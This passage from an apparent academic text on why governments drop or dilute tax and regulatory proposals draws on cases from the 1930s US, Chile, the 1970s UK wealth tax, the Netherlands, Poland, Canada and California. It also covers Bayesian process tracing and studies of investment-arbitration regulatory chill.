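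The states between 1929 and 1934 provide a better comparison, because public demand rose there too while firms could still move from one state to another. If demand alone had produced the Social Security Act, several industrial states should have passed unemployment insurance first. Only Wisconsin did so before the federal law was imminent, and it had tailored its law to meet employers' main objections. This suggests that the fear of firms leaving held states back, but it is not conclusive, because the states were also short of money. State and local tax revenue fell from 6.8 billion dollars in 1930 to 5.7 billion in 1932, and the legislature of a nearly bankrupt state might have avoided a new scheme even if firms had been unable to leave.

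The design of the federal law supports the same explanation. The law taxed payrolls throughout the country but let employers deduct what they paid into their own state's unemployment scheme. Firms in states with a scheme were therefore no longer at a disadvantage to firms in states without one. Paul Raushenbush and Elizabeth Brandeis, who had devised this arrangement in Wisconsin in 1933, evidently thought that competition between the states was the obstacle to such schemes.

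Employers also had to anticipate reactions. Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a private meeting in October 1934 that the businessmen on a government advisory council were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". They thought some law was inevitable and wanted a bearable one. A researcher who assumed their public support was sincere would wrongly conclude that business had got the law it wanted.

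The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks business had more influence than this. He argues that the reformers designed the law so that employers would come to accept it, and that employers' later acceptance shows the reformers judged them correctly. This would be an anticipated reaction built into the law. Hacker and Pierson reply that there is little evidence the reformers intended this, and that employers can get used to a law they could not stop. They do accept that worries about business confidence influenced the timing of the proposals and the decision to phase in payroll taxes over three years. Southern politicians also had farm and domestic workers excluded from social insurance, which left out three-fifths of Black Americans and protected the South's supply of cheap labour. Moving policy to the federal level reduced one fear, but people who benefited from the old arrangement could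 still obstruct the law.

### Taxes that leave investment unharmed

Besides comparing how governments behave, researchers can use a model to work out how far a government could go, and then check whether governments stop short of that limit. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a model to examine the claim that every government in a capitalist economy must protect the owners of wealth or lose their investment. They concluded that the claim is false once suitable taxes are in place, but can be true while investors are waiting for those taxes to take effect.

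Suppose a tax falls only on profits that a firm does not invest. The firm's owner has 100 in profit and a project that would return 110 next year. If the tax rate is 20 per cent, she can take the 100 out now and keep 80, or invest it, take out the 110 next year and keep 88, which is 10 per cent more. At a rate of 50 per cent, she can keep 50 now or 55 next year, which is again 10 per cent more. The government can therefore raise the rate and pass the money to wage earners without making any project less attractive.

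Now suppose that the rate is 20 per cent this year and she expects it to be 50 per cent next year. Investing still costs her 80 today, but she will keep only 55 of the 110. She takes the money out while the tax is low. If *r* is the project's return, *t*₁ the rate now and *t*₂ the rate she expects next year, each unit she gives up brings back

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *t*₂) / (1 − *t*₁)

When the two rates are equal, they cancel out and the tax does not affect her decision. An expected rise shrinks the return. If she will not invest for less than 5 per cent, an expected tax increase from 20 to 24 per cent is enough to stop this project. Once the higher rate is in force and she expects it to stay, she starts investing again.

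In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) extend the argument to capital that can move abroad. They find that mobility tightens the constraint only when investors expect taxes to rise. With stable rates and the right kind of tax, a government can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits whether or not capital can leave. They therefore doubt that growing mobility explains why tax rates on capital had fallen over the previous fifteen years.

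Sinn (1989) examined how far taxes that do not distort investment at a constant rate remain neutral when investors expect the rate to change. One of these taxes, which no country had introduced at the time, lets firms write off real investment immediately, much like the tax in the example. Korinek and Stiglitz (2009) found the same contrast for dividend taxes. In their model, an unforeseen permanent change has little effect on total investment, but firms alter their behaviour when they expect a change.

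These results matter for suppressed proposals because investors can respond to the proposal itself. A minister who announces a levy on uninvested profits for next year may lose investment this year, even if the levy would do no harm once in force. She could avoid this by introducing it without notice, but parties have to campaign, parliaments have to debate, and investors surprised once may expect another surprise. An opposition party that looks likely to win could also reduce investment before it takes office. Ministers and opposition parties may therefore find it safest to say nothing about the tax.

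The computed limit can therefore be far from the limit officials believe in. A minister who thinks any tax on profits drives firms away will drop levies that fall inside her policy space in the model. But she may be right for reasons the model leaves out. Firms can disguise their owners' spending as investment, for example by buying a yacht for the company, and a government that tried to stop this might tax real investment too.

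Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied how governments behaved in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with cuts in the tax burden on companies, and the cuts were larger during economic crises. Governments may have cut taxes because they feared losing investment, or because their economists had persuaded them that lower taxes are the right remedy for a slump. These governments were also responding to a fall in investment that had already happened, so the finding is only indirect evidence about governments that avoided such a fall by never raising taxes.

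### The global minimum tax as a test

If governments have kept company taxes low for fear that firms will leave, we should expect them to raise those taxes when leaving becomes less profitable. The global minimum tax was meant to make leaving less profitable. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country, and the first countries applied the rules in 2024. If the country where a group books its profits charges less, other countries can collect the difference. This scheme resembles the one Raushenbush and Brandeis designed, since a low rate no longer saves the firm anything.

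Before the minimum tax, a group that moved profits from a country taxing them at 25 per cent to one that did not tax them saved 25 percentage points. Under the minimum tax, it saves 10. The country with the 25 per cent rate therefore has less reason to fear losing profits, and is predicted to raise its rate or at least stop cutting it.

The clearest changes so far have come in countries that taxed below the floor. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large groups in 2025. Ireland kept its 12.5 per cent rate for smaller firms and raised the rate for large groups to 15. These governments no longer had to fear that a 15 per cent tax would drive large groups away, because the groups would have to pay it somewhere. The agreement also gave them a new reason to want the tax, since another government would collect any money they didn't. As in Washington in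 the 1930s, the fear of losing companies fell at the same time as the value of the tax rose.

Countries with rates above the floor are a better test, and their rates have moved in both directions. The Czech Republic raised its rate from 19 to 21 per cent in 2024, and Slovakia raised its rate for larger firms from 21 to 24 per cent in 2025. Germany, where firms also pay local business taxes, legislated in 2025 to cut its federal rate from 15 to 10 per cent by 2032. The Czech and Slovak governments were trying to reduce their deficits, so they might have raised taxes without any global agreement. A difference-in-differences estimate would compare countries that rely heavily on large multinationals with countries whose companies are mostly below the revenue threshold, where the agreement changed little, but it would need more budgets than there have been since 2024.

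The agreement has also left much of the threat in place. A group can exclude part of its profits from the minimum tax in proportion to its payroll and physical assets in a country, so moving a factory to a low-tax country can still pay when moving only the profits does not. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits booked elsewhere, though not from a top-up tax in the country where the profits arise. If rates do not rise, fear of exit may never have held them down, or governments may think that firms can still leave.

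### Threats that work leave no sanction to count

Research on economic sanctions has a closely related problem, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner described in "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003). Scholars had long judged sanctions mainly by cases in which they were imposed, and many concluded that they seldom work. Drezner argued that a government that expects to give in eventually does better to give in when threatened, before it suffers any damage, so the sanctions that are imposed fall mostly on governments determined to resist.

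Suppose a country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Sixty give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and ten of those give in. A researcher who studied only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 per cent, although the country got what it wanted in 70 of the 100 cases. Using data on American attempts at coercion, Drezner found that many ended at the threat stage, and that these attempts produced larger concessions on average than those that led to sanctions.

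His remedy was to count threats as well as sanctions, which is possible because governments often make threats in public or leave a diplomatic record of them. This captures the sixty countries in the example, but it misses a country that wanted to seize an American company's oil wells, expected the threat, and left the wells alone. It also misses the minister who dropped her levy before any employer had heard of it.

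## Tracing tax reforms that governments considered and dropped

The minister who dropped her levy may have left papers in her ministry, and officials may remember the discussion. *Process tracing* tests rival explanations of a single case against such documents, interviews with those involved and the order of events.

Suppose a researcher gets access to the files on the minister's levy. She first lists the options that officials considered. In January they offered the minister four ways to raise 400 million a year: the levy, a higher sales tax, an end to tax relief on company cars, and a freeze on public sector pay. The researcher then works out when each one disappeared. The pay freeze is missing from a 12 February draft. The levy is in the 3 March draft but not the 10 March draft, so the minister dropped it that week, and a letter that an employer sent her on 20 March cannot have been the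 reason.

Next, the researcher lists the rival explanations and considers what evidence she would expect to find if each were true. The minister may have feared that firms would leave, she may have disliked taxes on profits, or the tax office may have been unable to collect the levy. If the minister feared that firms would leave, somebody probably estimated before 10 March how many would go. The minister may also have asked for a milder version that firms would tolerate. If she rejected the levy on principle, she would have needed neither. The levy's absence from the budget does not help the researcher choose between the explanations, because all three predict it.

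### Putting numbers on the evidence

Researchers usually weigh such evidence by judgement. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman think they should reason according to Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to apply it to a single case. For two rival explanations, A and B, the rule is

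odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of finding the evidence if A is true) / (chance of finding it if B is true)

If fear and principle seem equally likely at first, the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher finds a minute from 5 March in which an official warns the minister about capital flight, meaning that firms and investors would move their money abroad. She judges that she would be six times more likely to find such a minute if the government had dropped the levy out of fear than if it had done so on principle. The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of fear, a probability of 6/7, or about 86 per cent. She then finds a speech from the minister's years in opposition that attacks taxes on profits on principle. She thinks she would be three times more likely to find this speech if the government had dropped the levy on principle, so she divides the odds by three, which gives 2 to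 1, or about 67 per cent.

She would get the same answer if she found the speech first. But she has to judge each new piece of evidence given what she already knows. If another official copied the warning into his own minute, she would expect to find the copy whatever the minister's reasons were. Multiplying the odds by six again for the copy would raise the probability of fear to 92 per cent, although she would have learned almost nothing.

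Fairfield and Charman also want researchers to test fear against specific rival explanations instead of "anything else", because nobody can say how likely a given meeting minute would be if "anything else" were true. The researcher might add the explanation that the tax office could not collect the levy. She would then give all three explanations the same starting probability and estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each one.

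| | Fear | Principle | Too hard to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the minute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of finding the speech | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The two multiplied | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Probability afterwards | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Fear is still twice as likely as principle, but its probability has dropped from 67 to 50 per cent because the researcher thought of another reason. If she thinks of a fourth, she has to recalculate the probabilities. Ministers also often have several reasons at once. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture as a separate explanation, such as "mostly fear, with some principle", although the boundaries between mixtures are hard to define.

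These numbers are guesses. Officials who dislike a tax may warn of capital flight whenever they want to stop it, in which case the minute might be only twice as likely if the government dropped the tax out of fear as if it dropped it on principle. The odds of fear after both pieces of evidence would then be 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning such numbers involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They suggest that researchers publish the ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds, so that people who disagree can see where. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defend the method in *Understanding Bayesianism* against scholars who doubt that it is worth the trouble. For suppressed proposals, the method probably helps most by making researchers ask how often they would have found the same minute if nobody had been afraid.

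### Reforms that business kept off the agenda in Latin America

Fairfield and Charman tried out the method on Chile's 2005 tax reform, a case from Fairfield's research. That research is one of the few attempts to study the reforms that governments considered and dropped as well as those they proposed. For *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America* (2010), Fairfield spent 18 months in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia and conducted 381 interviews, including with two former presidents and almost every finance minister who had served in the years she studied. She checked the interviews against records of congressional debates, newspapers and, in Chile, internal government reports. Her study covers 82 tax proposals, plus reforms that officials told her they had thought important but had not proposed.

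Fairfield divides a government's choice of proposal into four stages, which ministers need not follow in order. Officials rule out reforms that conflict with their economic principles, then those that the tax office could not administer, then those that they want but expect to provoke a damaging response. They choose among the rest according to how much money each would raise and what the country's institutions reward. Only reforms dropped because of the expected response are suppressed proposals. The scheme therefore distinguishes reforms that officials were afraid to propose from those they did not want, provided that officials report their reasons accurately. Fairfield notes that business may also affect the earlier stages, for instance by influencing who becomes finance minister. A reform may be missing because business helped to appoint an orthodox minister who never considered it.

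She also had to avoid circular reasoning. If she had inferred the power of business from low taxes, she could not have used that power to explain them. She therefore assessed business power by its sources, such as unity, ties to political parties and access to the press, and used the interviews to find out whether these had affected decisions.

In *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America*, Fairfield reports very different outcomes in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia. Chilean business was united and had close ties to right-wing parties, which were strong in the Senate. Centre-left governments rarely tried to raise taxes on profits more than slightly, and in 2009 the corporate rate was 17 per cent, the lowest in the region apart from Paraguay's. When the government needed money in 2003, it raised value-added tax instead of the corporate tax, which caused little conflict with business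 but annoyed the government's own supporters. In Argentina, business was divided and had weaker ties to Congress, and the corporate rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent. Bolivian business could not keep reforms off the agenda, but it was better than Argentine business at defeating proposed reforms. It stopped a tax on assets in 2004. Ordinary Bolivians had defeated an income tax through street protests the year before.

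A researcher who counted clashes would have seen business win fights in Bolivia and lose them in Argentina, but would have found few fights over the corporate tax in Chile, where business was strongest. According to Fairfield, Chilean governments mainly feared losing a political battle over that tax, and business had only weak structural power over it. This is an anticipated reaction to instrumental power, so a study that looked only for fear of falling investment would have missed it. Her evidence is weaker for 2006 to 2009 because, as she notes, Michelle Bachelet's government was less interested in making taxes fairer than the one before it, so some proposals may be missing from those years because ministers did not want them.

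A later change in Chilean politics helps to test her account. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 made inequality and the cost of education national issues. Bachelet returned to office in 2014 and introduced a large tax reform to pay for changes to education. According to Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, the protests broke business's implicit veto over tax policy. The government now valued the reform more than avoiding a fight, although business was no weaker or less hostile than before. If earlier governments had avoided such taxes because they disliked them, the protests would have had to change their minds about the merits as well as the politics, which is possible but less likely for a centre-left coalition. But nobody mobilised in support of the bill once it was in Congress. Business warned that investment would fall and unemployment would rise, and the government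 gave way on central parts of the reform.

### Britain's wealth tax, 1974 to 1976

Fairfield relied mainly on living witnesses, but for Britain's abandoned wealth tax, researchers can read what officials wrote to one another at the time. The Labour Party came to power early in 1974 after promising an annual tax on the wealth of the rich in its manifesto. The trade unions wanted the tax in return for wage restraint, but Labour had not introduced it when it left office in 1979. *Why was a wealth tax for the UK abandoned?* (Glennerster, 2012) traces the promise through the files of the Treasury and the Inland Revenue, the tax authority.

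| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1974 | The Inland Revenue tells the Chancellor, Denis Healey, that the tax is feasible and could become law in 1975 |
| 20 May 1974 | Treasury officials write a note on a "possible exodus of UK capital" |
| 7 June 1974 | Harold Lever, the Prime Minister's adviser on finance, warns him of a crisis of business confidence |
| 10 July 1974 | Treasury ministers and officials delay the consultation paper until August and favour an inquiry by a committee of MPs |
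| 1974–75 | Conservative MPs and academic critics dominate the committee's work |
| July 1975 | Healey and the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, agree to postpone legislation |
| 21 June 1976 | Healey advises Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, against publishing firm plans |
| 29 November 1976 | The government announces that it will not introduce the tax in that parliament |

In his 1989 memoirs, Healey wrote that in five years he had found it impossible to draft a wealth tax that would raise enough to be worth "the administrative cost and political hassle". This explanation does not involve capital leaving the country, and a researcher who had only the memoirs would probably conclude that the tax was too hard to collect. The files make that less convincing as a full explanation, because the brief Healey received in March 1974 already covered the staff and regional offices the tax would need,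 and he was delighted with it. Glennerster thinks the size of the administrative task nevertheless surprised ministers and the Treasury later on. He also points out that France introduced a similar tax a few years after the Treasury had decided that one was unworkable.

The evidence that officials feared investors is strong, but a mention of capital flight proves little by itself. In March 1974 the Inland Revenue cited the danger as a reason to legislate quickly, before people could move their money. Three months later Lever used worries about confidence to argue for more consultation. The economist Nicholas Kaldor, who had promoted the tax for more than twenty years, correctly warned that a committee of MPs would make the government lose political momentum.

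In 1975 the officials most involved met the head of the Treasury without any ministers present. They concluded that the tax would raise little money, be extremely difficult to administer, risk serious damage to the economy and meet serious opposition. The minutes therefore support several explanations, and Fairfield and Charman's mixtures describe them better than any single reason does. The advice from June 1976 is more specific. With the pound under pressure, officials told Healey that international observers were watching his economic management closely and that publishing plans for a wealth tax might look "irrelevant and unnecessarily provocative". Officials who thought the tax merely impractical would have had less reason to worry about how foreigners would react to published plans.

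Officials may, however, have chosen the argument most likely to persuade a Chancellor facing a currency crisis. When one official asked how the unions would take the loss of the tax, his superior replied, "We have won a battle for 'efficiency' not the war". This suggests that some officials opposed the tax on its merits. Ministers decided that the markets were the greater danger, but the exchange shows that the government also had reason to fear the unions, which might refuse to hold down wages if Labour broke its promise.

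On this evidence, fear of how investors would react probably explains why the government dropped the tax in June 1976, and it contributed to the earlier delays. It is less clear that Labour would have passed the tax if the pound had been secure. Lobbying seems to have mattered less, although the historian Brian Harrison sees the outcome as a victory for landowners and the middle class. The Treasury dismissed most of the groups that complained, but it reconsidered how to treat country houses and works of art after a campaign that collected a million signatures.

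The files also show that several economists wanted to tax people who received large gifts and inheritances instead of taxing everyone's wealth each year. The Inland Revenue accepted that this would go a long way towards breaking up large fortunes, but objected that it would raise much less money, and the manifesto had promised an annual tax. Nobody seems to have dropped this option for fear of a reaction, so a researcher who counted every missing wealth reform from the 1970s as a suppressed proposal would overstate the total.

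### A Dutch tax cut and a diluted Polish reform

Anticipating a reaction can also lead governments to propose something they would otherwise have left alone. In October 2017 the new Dutch government under Mark Rutte announced that it would abolish the tax on dividends, which no party in the coalition had mentioned in its election platform. Dutch shareholders could already deduct the tax from their income tax, so only foreign shareholders stood to gain. *How does business power operate?* (Babic, Huijzer and colleagues, 2022) traces the plan back to at least 2005. Large companies, including Shell and Unilever, had lobbied for it repeatedly. According to the paper, earlier governments did not act because they included the Labour Party or, between 2010 and 2012, because the financial crisis had left them short of money.

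By 2017 neither obstacle remained, and Unilever, which had both a British and a Dutch parent company, was deciding whether to base itself in Britain or the Netherlands. Rutte argued that companies would leave the Netherlands and take jobs with them if the tax stayed. The government's economic forecasters expected no effect on employment. In April 2018 it emerged that the coalition had relied on internal memos whose existence it had denied. The estimated cost later rose from 1.4 to 1.9 billion euros a year. Support in opinion polls fell from 25 per cent in November 2017 to 13 per cent the following September, yet the government persisted.

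On 5 October 2018 Unilever gave up its plan to move its headquarters to Rotterdam after a revolt by shareholders. Within hours the government said it would reconsider its plan to abolish the dividend tax, and a few days later it dropped the plan. The timing is good evidence that ministers cared about Unilever's move in particular, because any general case against the tax was the same after Unilever's decision as before it. But the plan was unpopular, and ministers may also have been glad of an excuse to abandon it. Babic and colleagues think public opposition may have been necessary for the withdrawal but was not enough. The government replaced the plan with less controversial tax cuts for companies, so it evidently still believed it had to please them.

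The case is only partly about anticipated reactions, because Unilever and Shell had told the government what they wanted. It is hard to say how much of Rutte's fear came from his own reading of the economy and how much from years of lobbying. Babic and colleagues consider this mixture normal. In their framework, governments believe business has structural power because they think firms could sack workers, move abroad or win over the press, and firms can influence those beliefs directly.

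*Business power against redistribution* (Sawulski, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to a Polish reform that the government proposed and then weakened. In May 2021 the ruling Law and Justice party announced a plan to lower taxes on small incomes and raise them on large ones, especially those of self-employed people. By official estimates, 17.8 million people would gain and 2.7 million would lose. Over the next four months the government made three important changes, all benefiting the self-employed. The reform's annual cost rose from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of GDP, and the average loss for the richest tenth of households fell by almost half.

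Sawulski and colleagues examined outside experts' comments on the plan in three leading newspapers. Employers' organisations made more than 40 per cent of the 207 comments, while trade unions made only five comments. Business representatives predicted that investment would fall and many specialists would leave for countries such as Cyprus and the Czech Republic. Mining companies had given similar warnings about a proposed tax in Australia. In a June survey, 23 per cent of Poles expected to gain from the reform and 30 per cent expected to lose.

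Dilution is easier to measure than proposals never made because the researcher has the original plan and the final law, but it is harder to say why the government gave way. The press coverage may have made ministers fear losing investment, or only votes. They also had trouble within their coalition. Jarosław Gowin, a deputy prime minister who had criticised the tax plan, lost his post in August 2021, and his party left the government. The comparison also starts in May, by which time ministers might already have removed whatever they thought business would never accept. They might equally have asked for more than they wanted so that they would have something to concede.

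### Threats made in public

Canada is the clearest contrast because the threat there was explicit. In 2024 its parliament passed a 3 per cent digital services tax on the revenue that large technology companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump said he was ending trade talks with Canada because of the tax and would announce new tariffs within a week. On 29 June the Canadian government said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

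Researchers can explain this reversal from the public record. The government had defended the tax for several years and was about to collect it, then dropped it two days after the threat. Some Canadian business groups also opposed the tax, but they had done so before that weekend. Researchers cannot tell from the public record whether Canadian ministers have since left other measures alone because they remember that weekend.

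In California, the proposal came from a health workers' union rather than the government. SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West drafted an initiative for a one-off 5 per cent tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than a billion dollars who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The earliest Californians could vote on it was at the general election of 3 November 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax, arguing that a state could not tax wealth on its own because its residents could move to the other 49. In the last weeks of 2025, the press reported that companies linked to Google co-founder Larry Page were leaving the state, and investor Peter Thiel's firm announced an office in Miami. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he was perfectly fine with paying. Reports of departures are poor evidence of how many people would leave, since a billionaire who wants to stop a tax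 has a reason to publicize his departure, and opening an office is not the same as moving.

Researchers also disagreed about how much the tax would raise. The academics who helped design it, among them the economist Emmanuel Saez, expected about 100 billion dollars. A Hoover Institution group led by Joshua Rauh estimated about 40 billion, partly because some billionaires had already left, and argued that the state could lose more in future income tax than it gained. The state's Legislative Analyst expected tens of billions in one-off revenue and a continuing loss of income tax of hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. The designers had set the residence date before the vote so that nobody could avoid the tax by leaving during the campaign. But they published the proposal in the autumn of 2025, which gave people some weeks to move before that date. Przeworski and Wallerstein identified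 this problem, in which investors respond to a tax before it exists.

The union's initiative is useful for studying anticipated reactions because it led Governor Newsom to state his view of a tax he would not have proposed himself. His statements do not settle whether he would want such a tax if every state had one.

### What files and memories leave out

Process tracing works best when the reasons for a decision were written down and researchers can read them. Britain used to keep most government papers closed for thirty years and has since cut that to twenty, while some governments never open theirs. Interviews can fill part of the gap, but Fairfield's informants, especially in Argentina, often struggled to remember reforms from the early 1990s when she met them about fifteen years later. She therefore concentrated on the late 1990s onwards. Decisions made fifteen to twenty years ago may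 be hard to trace because memories are no longer reliable and the archives are still closed.

People also have reasons to misremember. A former minister may blame the markets for the loss of a reform she never much liked, because that sounds better to her party than saying she changed her mind. Or she may blame practical difficulties because she doesn't want to admit she was afraid. Fairfield thought that officials had little reason to mislead a foreign academic, and she compared several accounts of each decision, which catches individual errors but not a story that a whole cabinet has come to believe. The same doubt applies to interviews with Canadian officials about whether they feared arbitration claims.

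Releasing government records sooner might not make dropped reforms easier to trace. The Treasury officials who discussed the wealth tax in 1975 marked their minutes "secret" and could expect nobody outside government to read them for decades. Dutch ministers had to release their memos within months of the decision. Officials who expect early release may put less in writing, and a later researcher would find no mention of capital flight in the file and conclude that nobody had worried about it.

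The method also works only if someone has raised the option. British voters knew about the wealth tax because Labour had promised it, and Fairfield could ask about Chile's corporate tax because ministers had discussed raising it. An official who learned early in his career that a certain tax was hopeless might never list it as an option, or even think of it when a researcher asked. Fairfield's starting point, the set of reforms that would raise revenue given a country's existing taxes and distribution of wealth, partly solves this problem. A researcher can draw up that set and ask why some of the reforms were never considered. She would then have to judge which of those the government would have wanted.

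## Investment arbitration and regulations never passed

The files on Labour's wealth tax mention capital flight, but the Treasury could not learn from them exactly what investors would do or how much it would cost. Investment treaties, by contrast, specify which foreign investors may claim compensation from a government, and for what kinds of treatment. Critics argue that fear of these claims leads governments to delay, weaken or abandon regulation, an effect they call *regulatory chill*. If a government abandons a rule for this reason before announcing it, the rule is a suppressed proposal. Delayed and weakened rules are easier to find, because somebody outside government has usually seen the original plan.

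### How a claim works

Suppose a foreign company owns a gold mine and the government bans open-pit mining in forests. If the company's home country has an investment treaty with the host country, the company can usually claim compensation through *investor-state arbitration*. The investor sues the state before a tribunal formed only for that dispute (Howse, *International Investment Law and Arbitration*). Each side normally picks one arbitrator, and they agree on a third. Most treaties promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", forbid discrimination against them, and require compensation for expropriation, which can include regulation that destroys an investment's value.

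The tribunal can order the government to pay but cannot make it lift the ban. Tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions, and there is usually no appeal. The American businessman Ronald Lauder brought two claims against the Czech Republic over the same television station, one in his own name and one through his Dutch company, and the two tribunals reached opposite conclusions.

In the model of ten reforms, *c* was the harm a government expected from a reaction. For a treaty claim, the government's lawyers can try to estimate *c*. Suppose the mining company is certain to claim, defending the case would cost 8 million dollars, and the government has a 30 per cent chance of losing 200 million. The expected cost is 8 + 0.3 × 200 = 68 million, so the government should go ahead if it values the ban at more than that. But the treaty is vague, and the lawyers may only be able to put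 the chance of losing between 10 and 60 per cent. The expected cost could then be anything from 28 to 128 million. A cautious government might plan for the higher figure and drop a ban that would have been worth the risk.

More than 2,600 investment agreements were in force in 2025, according to *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms*, a French central bank bulletin by Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026). Investors filed 1,325 known claims against 133 countries between 1987 and 2023. The true number is probably higher, because there is no public register of claims. Poorer countries have faced most of the claims and paid more when they lost.

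| | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | About 20% | About 80% |
| Rulings for the state | 53.8% | 40.5% |
| Rulings for the investor | 30.3% | 34.2% |
| Settlements | 15.9% | 25.3% |
| Average award to a winning investor | 113 million dollars | 285 million dollars |

The average for emerging economies leaves out 40 billion dollars that a tribunal awarded against Russia in 2014 over the oil company Yukos and that Russia has not paid. Future claims could be larger than past ones. The bulletin cites an estimate that investors could claim between 92 and 340 billion dollars if governments stopped treaty-protected oil and gas projects between 2022 and 2050.

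Arbitration is useful for studying anticipated reactions because researchers can read the threat in the treaty and date each claim. Exposure to claims also varies with the investor's nationality. A ban on open-pit mining may allow a Canadian company to bring a claim, but not a local company or one whose home country has no treaty with the host. This variation is not random. Governments often sign treaties to attract foreign investment, so those most exposed to claims may also be the least inclined to upset investors.

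### Claims, threats and precautions

A government might decide not to regulate because an investor has filed a claim, because an investor has threatened one, or because its own officials have read the treaty and want to avoid a dispute. Each situation leaves different evidence.

| What has happened | What the government might do | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An investor has filed a claim | Put similar rules on hold until the tribunal decides | Usually a public record of the claim and its dates |
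| An investor has threatened a claim | Withdraw or soften the rule in question | Perhaps a letter, which both sides may keep private |
| Nobody has objected | Drop or rewrite a draft after legal advice | Internal papers, if any |

*Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, a 2019 working paper by Berge and Berger, gives examples of governments yielding to investors when faced with an actual or possible arbitration claim. After the Swedish energy company Vattenfall filed a claim against Germany, the authorities in Hamburg gave it a more favourable permit for a coal-fired power station. Guatemala's government, fearing a costly claim, reversed its decision to close the Marlin mine. Indonesia allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after companies threatened arbitration, and its environment minister said the country could not afford the compensation.

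Ghana also let a few companies mine in protected forests after threats of arbitration. People there at the time reported that the government expected to win but feared for its reputation with investors. Canada and South Africa, home to some of the companies, had no investment treaty in force with Ghana, although those companies might have been able to claim under another country's treaty. The fear of arbitration was partly a fear of losing investment, which would have existed without any treaty.

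These cases show that chill happens, but not how often. Berge and Berger point out that neither governments nor investors have much reason to publicise a government's retreat, so the known cases may be extreme ones. Researchers also tend to choose cases in which somebody has already noticed a retreat. Threats are common, though. According to *Protecting noncommunicable disease prevention policy in trade and investment agreements*, informal challenges to health measures are more frequent than formal disputes.

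### Environmental rules in 112 countries

To find out whether chill is widespread, Berge and Berger studied 112 countries that had faced at least one claim between 1990 and 2017. Their data covered 855 claims, of which 133 concerned environmental measures. They used a database of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization to count the environmental laws, regulations and policies each country issued each year. They tested whether a country issued fewer rules when more claims were pending against it, or in the year after it lost one. Some countries report their laws more fully than others, so Berge and Berger compared each country with itself in other years.

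Berge and Berger found that, overall, countries did not issue significantly fewer environmental rules while investment claims against them were pending or after losing one. The result was the same when only environmental claims were counted. Losing a claim did not make poor countries regulate less either, although Berge and Berger had expected it to.

The result for pending claims changed when Berge and Berger took account of *regulatory capacity*, which they measured with an index from about −2 to 2 that combines World Bank ratings of countries' regulation and civil services. In states scoring above about 1.5, more pending claims were associated with fewer new rules. Only Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, Germany, the United States and Belgium had an average score that high. In states scoring up to 0.5, which included Costa Rica, Mexico and Turkey, more pending claims were associated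 with more new rules. They call this "regulatory heating". A fall in some countries and a rise in others can therefore average out to an overall effect near zero.

The published version, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger 2021), still finds that the negative relationship between claims and later regulation is stronger in states with capable bureaucracies. Berge and Berger had predicted this in 2019, which makes it more convincing than a pattern they found afterwards. They reasoned that a capable civil service will hear about a claim, tell the ministries that write similar rules, and hold those rules back while it assesses the risk. A disorganised government may carry on because its environment ministry doesn't know about the claim.

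Heating is harder to explain, and part of it may reflect reverse causation. A government that begins regulating heavily gives investors more to complain about, so claims may arrive while it is still issuing rules at a high rate. Berge and Berger adjust for the previous year's rules, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

The environmental claims in their data also include disputes over subsidy cuts. Spain faced dozens of claims from investors objecting to a retreat from green policy after it reduced its support for renewable energy during a financial crisis. Yet Spain, as quoted in Tienhaara (2026), blamed arbitration for discouraging governments from promoting the energy transition. A government may decide not to offer a subsidy if it cannot later cut it without paying compensation.

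### Waiting for Australia

A count of every environmental rule may miss a delay to one particular kind. Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) therefore looked at tobacco rules. The cigarette company Philip Morris filed a claim against Uruguay in 2010 over its health warnings and another against Australia in 2011 over plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. Moehlecke found that other governments were slower to adopt the kinds of measure Philip Morris had challenged, but found no delay in related tobacco measures. According to Iberrakene and colleagues, her results also show that emerging economies delayed longer than advanced ones.

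*Information and risk*, a University of Texas thesis on the same subject, used monthly data for 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. It found that the challenged policies spread more slowly than comparable undisputed ones while the cases were pending.

This comparison works like difference-in-differences, with the unchallenged tobacco measures as the baseline. It largely rules out a general loss of interest in tobacco control, which would have slowed the other measures too. But Australia was the first country to introduce plain packaging, in 2012, and other governments may have waited to see whether it reduced smoking. They had less reason to wait for evidence about familiar measures such as advertising bans.

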